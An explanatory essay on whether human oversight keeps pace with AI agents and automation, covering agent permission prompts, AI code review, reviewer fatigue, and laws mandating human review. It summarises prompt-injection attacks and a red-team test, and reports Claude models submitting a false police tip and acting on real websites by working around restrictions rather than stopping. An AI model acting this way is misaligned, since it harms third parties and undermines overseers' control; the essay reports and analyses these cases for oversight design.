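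In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the shared code's history. The user knows what she meant, which is a good reason to ask her. The company says auto mode does not replace careful human review of critical systems, and it still recommends such review for high-stakes changes.

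Evidence from real use is weaker than evidence from the tester experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

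The developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so attacks aimed at the current system might succeed.

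### More code than people can read

Unlike permission prompts, which concern single commands, code review has to cover everything the agents produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If review time had stayed the same, reviewers would have had an eighth as much time for each line.

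Code output is also growing elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, on the code-hosting site GitHub at about one billion in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* discusses data from the analytics company GitClear that show roughly four times the code for about a tenth more delivered value, and all of that code still needs review.

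Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests. The average request was 154% larger and took 91% longer to review, and bugs per developer rose by 9%. Twice as many requests at two and a half times the average size would mean about five times as much code to check. The teams were not randomly chosen to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of these results.

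For *State of AI vs Human Code Generation* (2025), CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 pull requests from open-source projects. It found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI as in those written by people alone. Reviewers therefore seem to need more time per change while the number of changes is growing.

Trellis (2026) found less strain in its own engineering team. Pull requests merged per month rose by 55% in total and human review comments by 19%, so each request received about 23% fewer comments on average. This could reflect either better code or less thorough reading. The study found no significant link between AI use and friction in review, though Trellis acknowledges that its sample was small.

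### Who still approves the changes?

Anthropic responded by having AI agents review the code too. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) says that reviewers had been skimming many pull requests instead of reading them properly. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before it used the review tool to 54% afterwards. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong, but that figure doesn't measure how many faults the tool missed.

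When that article appeared in March 2026, a person still approved every change, but by July this was no longer true for some of the company's products. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic says that a designated owner still manually reviews all changes to the most critical parts, while Claude increasingly does the whole review for the outer layers. The team took more than six months to reach this point, and removed human reviewers from particular files once the automated review was catching "100% of the issues there".

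Under that standard, a fault that both the people and the software overlook does not count as an issue until it causes trouble. To address this, the team traces each incident to the changes behind it and adds those changes to the tests for its automated reviewer. This works best where failures are visible and repairable, as they often are in the outer layers of a product.

Where people still review code, their task has changed. The technical publisher O'Reilly describes a process in which the human reviewer usually skims for obvious problems and violations of design principles, assuming other checks have shown that the code works. The engineer who submits a change is responsible for it even after release and does not rely on colleagues to find mistakes. This gives the engineer a reason to check the change properly, provided she understands what the agent wrote.

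Other organisations have returned to requiring more human approval. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Amazon's retail business, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed parts of the account and denied that AI-written code had caused the outages. Such a rule gives the decision to a more knowledgeable person but adds work for the smallest group of reviewers.

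*The Final Bottleneck*, an essay from February 2026, recommends limiting incoming work when one stage becomes much faster than the next. Its example is Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people who are not already trusted. Reviewers can then examine the remaining requests properly, but the project turns away some good contributions from strangers.

### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

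The problem described so far is that people have too many decisions to make in the time available. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing agents also makes people worse at it.

Their argument starts from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine handles more of the work, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to take over when something unusual happens. Agents also produce plans, commands and explanations faster than people can read them. Developers therefore take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes the tests.

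Careless approvals could also make the agents worse, because developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make careless approval even more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

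Most of the evidence that people lose skills comes from other kinds of work. Scientific American describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced doctors in Poland who examine patients' bowels with a camera. The doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign AI at random, so changes in patients or workload may have contributed to the drop. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of developers who have spent months approving an agent's commands.

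Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's success in learning to judge search results doesn't show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because reading them takes attention the user no longer has.

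Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers could have agents finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review as a whole, and use automated checks for anything that needs no judgment. Employers could plant known errors, enforce breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also stop rewarding sheer output. Tracking how quickly people approve work might reveal fading attention, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and employees may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing properly.

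Much of this agrees with the case for asking people for approval less often. In a sample of almost a million actions on Anthropic's public interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If agents asked for approval only before those actions, a person would see one request for every 125 actions and have more time to consider each one. However, Claude classified the actions, and if it mistook an irreversible action for a reversible one, the person would not be asked about it.

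The main disagreement is about whether someone the agent seldom consults can still give a good answer. Users' expertise matters. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, 15% of sessions by novices ended in verified success, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. The more expert users also had the agent do more work per instruction, so they could delegate a great deal without losing control of the result. However, the study did not track whether individuals' expertise lasted. If it came from years of doing the work themselves, the next generation of developers may not acquire it by approving an agent's plans.

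### Half an hour to stop an intruder

Developers can usually let an agent's request wait, but a security team facing an intruder often cannot. Breakout time is the time between an intruder taking over one computer and moving to another in the same network. The security company CrowdStrike reported in its *2026 Global Threat Report* that the average breakout time for criminal groups fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, when the fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

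An analyst who opens an alert after 10 minutes and needs another 15 to understand it would beat the average intruder by four minutes. A further five-minute delay in a queue would make her too late, and the fastest intruders would beat her even without it. Security teams therefore often authorise software in advance to cut a suspicious computer off from the rest of the network. The analyst investigates afterwards and reconnects the computer if the alarm was false.

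Whether isolation should be automatic depends on what the computer does. Suppose that an intrusion that spreads costs $500,000 and that isolation always stops it. If isolating an employee's laptop costs $200 in lost work, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real intrusion exceeds 0.04%. If isolating a server that runs a hospital's records costs $50,000, the chance must exceed 10%. A hospital could reasonably let software isolate laptops immediately but require a person's approval to isolate that server. If isolation is automatic, an attacker might also set off alarms to shut staff out of their own systems.

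Software can also repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Ghanem cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which prohibited human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found, and they discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Each task cost about $152 on average. The contest did not test what happens when a repair interrupts a live service, so a company might have software write the repair immediately but let a person decide when to install it.

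### A false tip that took two months to find

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works only if someone does it in time. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

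The tip was marked as spam and apparently did little harm. If detectives had taken it seriously, they could have spent those two months investigating an innocent person, and a correction in September would not have undone that. Requiring approval first would have done little harm here, because an agent in a test rarely has an urgent reason to send information to the police.

Anthropic described this and other incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension replaced late review with a limit set in advance that does not depend on the model's compliance.

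### Developers who slow themselves down

AI developers also decide how fast they build new models, which determines how much time their staff have to examine each one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably its models behave as intended).

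As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. The wait is a hold, like a bank's delay of a suspicious payment. Without it, a new model could help design its successor before anyone had finished examining the new model.

The effect on the overall pace of AI may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. A likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the delay.

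The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared the company will be. Six weeks could be valuable if staff use them to close a serious security gap, even if the date hardly moves. The 14-day wait could end before the examination is finished. If researchers may then start using the model without anyone's approval, when they start depends only on the date. If they need approval first, the reviewers can take longer, although every extra day gives competitors more time to catch up.

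## Law: duties to involve a person and deadlines that favour machines

Anthropic chose its 14-day wait and can shorten it at any time. Laws bind organisations more firmly. Some require a person to take part in decisions about loans, jobs or medical care. Others favour automated systems by giving companies a fixed number of hours to act, so a company with slow reviewers may break the law.

### When a decision counts as automated

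Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it. Under the first two exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. In those cases the software makes the final decision, and a human reviews it only on request.

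The restrictions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, describe the criticism that a company can avoid them by adding a person, even one who merely rubber-stamps the software's recommendation. To address this, guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. Considering a whole file takes more than a second, but the guidelines set no minimum time for the review.

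In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender decided. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with poor scores. If the score had not counted as a decision, the applicant could not have found out how it worked, because the lender did not know and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain.

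Züger and colleagues take the ruling to mean that a process remains automated if a person simply accepts the recommendation. This is a natural reading, but the ruling concerned two separate companies, and the reading extends it to reviewers who work within a single company.

The Court did not define "draws strongly", which describes the score's influence rather than the reviewer's care. Careful reviewers may follow an accurate score as often as careless ones do, so a court would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as which documents they opened and for how long.

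Enforcement has concentrated on easier cases. Neither of two decisions involving Uber depended on how long someone spent on a driver's file. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of EU data protection authorities, lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that software deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 with no human review. Uber has appealed. Earlier, in 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court considered individual drivers' cases in which Uber said its staff took part. The court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had.

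That may change in 2027. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its next joint enforcement action. Inspectors could ask for the timestamps to check whether a recruiter really considered each rejection.

### Volume as a reason to leave people out

Under the 2018 guidelines, a high volume of cases can also justify automation. In their example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a job and cannot practically shortlist candidates without software. Automated rejection may then be "necessary" for entering into a contract. An employer could therefore attract more applications by making it very easy to apply, then cite their number to justify not having people read them.

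In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that the proposal would replace a general ban on automated decisions with rules that allow them more easily. The member states then resisted part of the change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed a Council text that appeared to keep the article's structure.

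The Council kept a less visible change in its later text. Recital 38 of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, provides that an organisation may fully automate a contract decision even if a person could also take it. A bank with enough loan officers to review every application could then still argue that automation was necessary, because the officers' availability would no longer count against the bank.

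None of this is law yet, so the 2018 wording of Article 22 still applies. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. A draft report in Parliament largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

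### The AI Act: a trained person with a stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

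These duties are more specific than Article 22, but they do not mention time. Suppose an employer assigns one well-trained overseer to software that screens 5,000 applicants a day. She may reject any result and can switch the system off. With six productive hours a day, she has about four seconds per applicant. A regulator could argue that her oversight is not "effective" or that she lacks support, but that argument would depend on how the duties are interpreted. According to the EDPS briefing, which gives no legal interpretation, human judgment can help in unforeseen situations only if the person has enough time to react.

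Remote identification by face or another bodily feature is the only area where Article 14 specifies how many people must agree. Two competent people must separately confirm the system's match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also delayed the Act's start date for these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the duties for systems such as recruitment and credit scoring, including human oversight, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

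The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The European Parliament and Council cited the burden on smaller companies. Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems from the new start date.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to comply with the oversight rules or how to enforce them. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, because the Act provides for fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 26, but the complaint about compliance is harder to dismiss. McClune also cites a report that several contractors who graded model answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. An employer that records only who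 signed would not notice that AI had done the work.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers may make regulations defining what counts as meaningful involvement.

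The Act rejects token involvement but makes automation easier. An organisation can now automate a decision without relying on one of the three narrow exceptions, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Many people who would have had a right to human involvement before a decision now have to request it afterwards.

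Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, written under the earlier law, is more practical than the statute. Under that guidance, the regulator may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they really assessed the cases. The office also suggests testing reviewers with misleading data that should make them disagree.

### Doctors who must read the file

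American insurance laws describe the reviewer's duties in the most detail. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the specific clinical issue to deny care as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Arizona has required a medical director since July 2026 to review each denial individually, use independent judgment and avoid relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

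| Rule | In effect from | Authority | Competence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | In guidelines | In guidelines | No minimum |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Required | Required | No minimum |
| UK Act of 2025 | February 2026 | Part of "meaningful" | Part of "meaningful" | No minimum |
| California insurance law | January 2025 | The clinician decides | In the specific clinical issue | No minimum, but must consider the patient's history |
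| Arizona insurance law | July 2026 | Independent judgment | Medical director | No minimum, but must review each denial |

A duty to read something implies a minimum time for reading it. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described, cannot have considered 50 medical histories. An investigator could prove this from computer records without showing that any denial was wrong.

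Insurers also face deadlines. California gives them five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. Since January 2026, federal rules have given Medicare Advantage plans and some other insurers seven days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. A doctor can read a file in that time, so the pressure comes from the number of requests rather than the time allowed for each. An insurer can comply with both sets of rules by employing enough doctors.

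### One hour, 24 hours and 48 hours

Rules on illegal content online have the best-known deadlines. Since June 2022, an EU regulation has required companies that host content in the EU to remove terrorist material within one hour of receiving an official order. An official has already judged the material by then, so the company mainly has to carry out the order. For that, it needs somebody on duty at night more than it needs software that recognises terrorism. Authorities also cannot use the regulation to force companies to adopt automated tools.

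Germany's Network Enforcement Act left platforms to decide whether posts were unlawful. From 2018, large social networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days, with fines of up to €50 million. Critics expected the networks to delete anything doubtful, since they could be fined for failing to remove posts but not for removing them wrongly.

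William Echikson and Olivia Knodt examined the first half-year's reports in *Germany's NetzDG* (2018).

| Platform | Items in complaints | Items removed |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 214,827 | 27% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 11% |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21% |

The platforms rejected most complaints, which does not fit a policy of deleting everything. But they also checked posts against their own rules, and the reports do not show how many lawful posts they removed. Facebook's number was low because its complaint form was hard to find, and German authorities later fined the company for incomplete reporting. The Act's deadlines ended in 2024, when the EU's Digital Services Act replaced them. The new law requires platforms to decide on complaints promptly but does not set a fixed number of hours.

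In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable, but one that misses the deadline faces enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. An overloaded platform is therefore safest removing whatever it has not had time to check. That default may be right for a victim whose pictures are spreading, but people can also use false requests to suppress lawful images.

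France's Constitutional Council rejected a similar arrangement in June 2020. The planned law would have given websites one hour to obey police orders against terrorist content and 24 hours to judge complaints about other illegal posts. The Council objected that an appeal would not have suspended the one-hour order and that a company could not have obtained a court ruling before the deadline.

### Did the deadlines automate moderation?

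Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain each restriction they impose and send the explanation to a public EU database. Each entry records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated. *The DSA's Transparency Database*, by Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci, analyses 353 million entries from the eight largest social media platforms, covering the database's first 100 days from September 2023.

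That is about 3.5 million restrictions a day. If a person spent 30 seconds on each, the platforms would need about 4,900 moderators working six productive hours every day. This doesn't count the time spent on posts they examined and left up. The European Commission knew of only 349 one-hour removal orders by the end of 2023, or about 18 a month since the rule began. Almost all entries in the database cite breaches of the platforms' own terms rather than illegality, so no statutory removal deadline applied to them.

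Volume therefore explains most of the automation better than deadlines do, and the timing supports this. In November 2017, more than four years before the one-hour rule applied, Facebook reported that it found 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content it removed before any user flagged it. But Britain's prime minister had called in September for removal within two hours, so companies may have automated partly to avoid stricter laws.

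The share of automated decisions is harder to establish. TikTok stated in 2025 that automation found and removed more than 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules, but this self-reported figure does not cover the EU separately. A single percentage for the whole database would be misleading because Google Shopping filed more entries than any social network in the early months, mostly about product listings.

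Trujillo and colleagues found large differences in how much automation the eight platforms reported, and many inconsistent entries, especially from X. The "partly automated" category can include both a moderator who accepts a recommendation in two seconds and one who studies a post for ten minutes. The database leaves out posts that platforms decided to keep and does not record how long a complaint waited. It also began years after the German deadlines, so nobody can use it to compare moderation before and after them.

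### Do oversight duties protect people?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that legal duties to involve a person can do harm. People often fail to correct algorithms, but their presence makes a faulty system look safe and lets its owner blame the reviewer. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the system.

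The experiments described earlier support the claim about failed corrections, but they do not show that agencies would abandon bad systems if they could not point to a reviewer. Green's test would also be hard for good systems to pass, because evidence about rare errors takes a long time to collect.

Crootof and colleagues accept that careless mandates for human involvement fail, but they want lawmakers to specify the person's role. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, keeping the system running when it breaks down, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected and taking responsibility. Another is slowing the process down, which they call a friction role.

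The roles need different amounts of time. A fraud analyst who is supposed to correct mistakes needs the file and several minutes. If her role is to slow payments down, the power to hold them may be enough. If the bank employs her to take the blame, it needs only her name on the form. Any of these roles satisfies a law that requires "a human", including the last, which costs the bank the least and gives customers the least protection.

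They also show that liability rules can both encourage companies to involve people and discourage them from doing so. For example, a hospital might want a doctor to sign off so that she shares the liability, while the doctor might avoid overruling the software for fear of a lawsuit if it was right. They cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as better models, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act as one to avoid. Nuclear regulators, for example, consider how long an operator needs to respond before they allow a design to depend on her.

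In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that those who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. A machine could not stand trial as a human judge could, so it would fail this requirement even if it were more accurate. Aziz Huq disagrees in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He argues that human decisions can also be biased and opaque, and he prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

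The argument from role reversal is strongest for criminal punishment and weak for a blocked card payment, where most customers probably just want the right answer quickly. It also does not support hurried approval, because someone with a right to a human decision has not received one if the human never read the case.

### Laws that create time

Instead of requiring a person's presence, a law can stop an action from taking effect until someone has had time to consider it.

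| Tool | Example | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Background checks on US gun buyers | The dealer may sell the gun after three business days |
| Payment hold | Suspicious payments in the UK | The bank must make or refuse the payment after four business days |
| Suspended effect | Objections to official decisions in Germany | The decision normally stays suspended |
| Volume limit | Cervical smear tests in the US | The remaining slides wait |

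The American gun check shows why the default after a deadline matters. Most checks finish within minutes, but an examiner sometimes has to look for missing records. In 2015, an FBI examiner had not found the relevant record about Dylann Roof when the three days ran out, and a dealer sold him a pistol. Roof used it to kill nine people at a church in Charleston. The FBI's director later said that Roof should not have been able to buy it. In 2022, Congress allowed up to ten business days for checks on some buyers under 21, but the sale can still proceed if the check is unfinished when the time runs out.

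Some waiting periods work even if nobody reviews the decision. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin's *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (2017) compared changes in state laws and estimated that a delay of a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17%. The likely reason is that some angry buyers calm down. A hold on a payment can similarly help if the customer realises during the delay that her caller was a thief.

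Whether a decision should take effect during an appeal depends on how much waiting would harm each side. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because a poor family might have nothing to live on in the meantime. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let officials stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. Courts have since weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. This test closely resembles the earlier calculation of when review is worthwhile, although judges do not assign numbers to these factors.

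Michigan's unemployment agency, rather than suspending its decisions, seized people's money before some of them knew they had been accused. Suspending decisions during appeals has a drawback, though, because a person with a hopeless case can appeal just to delay the outcome. German law therefore makes exceptions to suspension, for example for taxes and urgent measures.

The Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post automatically, but the platform may not decide the user's complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the complaint process. The post can stay down while the complaint is pending, and a correct decision three weeks later is of little use for a comment about the previous day's football match.

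Legal limits on how many cases a person may review are rare, but American laboratories have had one for decades. Congress tightened the rules for laboratories after newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked staff had missed cervical cancers. One person may now examine at most 100 smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. That averages 4.8 minutes per slide, so she can spend two minutes on an easy slide and ten on a difficult one. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases it judged negative, including some from women with a higher risk of cancer. At 100 cases a day, the Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months would have needed almost five years.

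Some imaging systems pick out the parts of a slide that a person should look at, and regulators count a slide as half if the person examines only those parts. This doubles the daily limit to 200 slides, or 2.4 minutes each. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology considered the official limits too high for this kind of work and recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day. The regulation forbids laboratories to use the maximum as a performance target.
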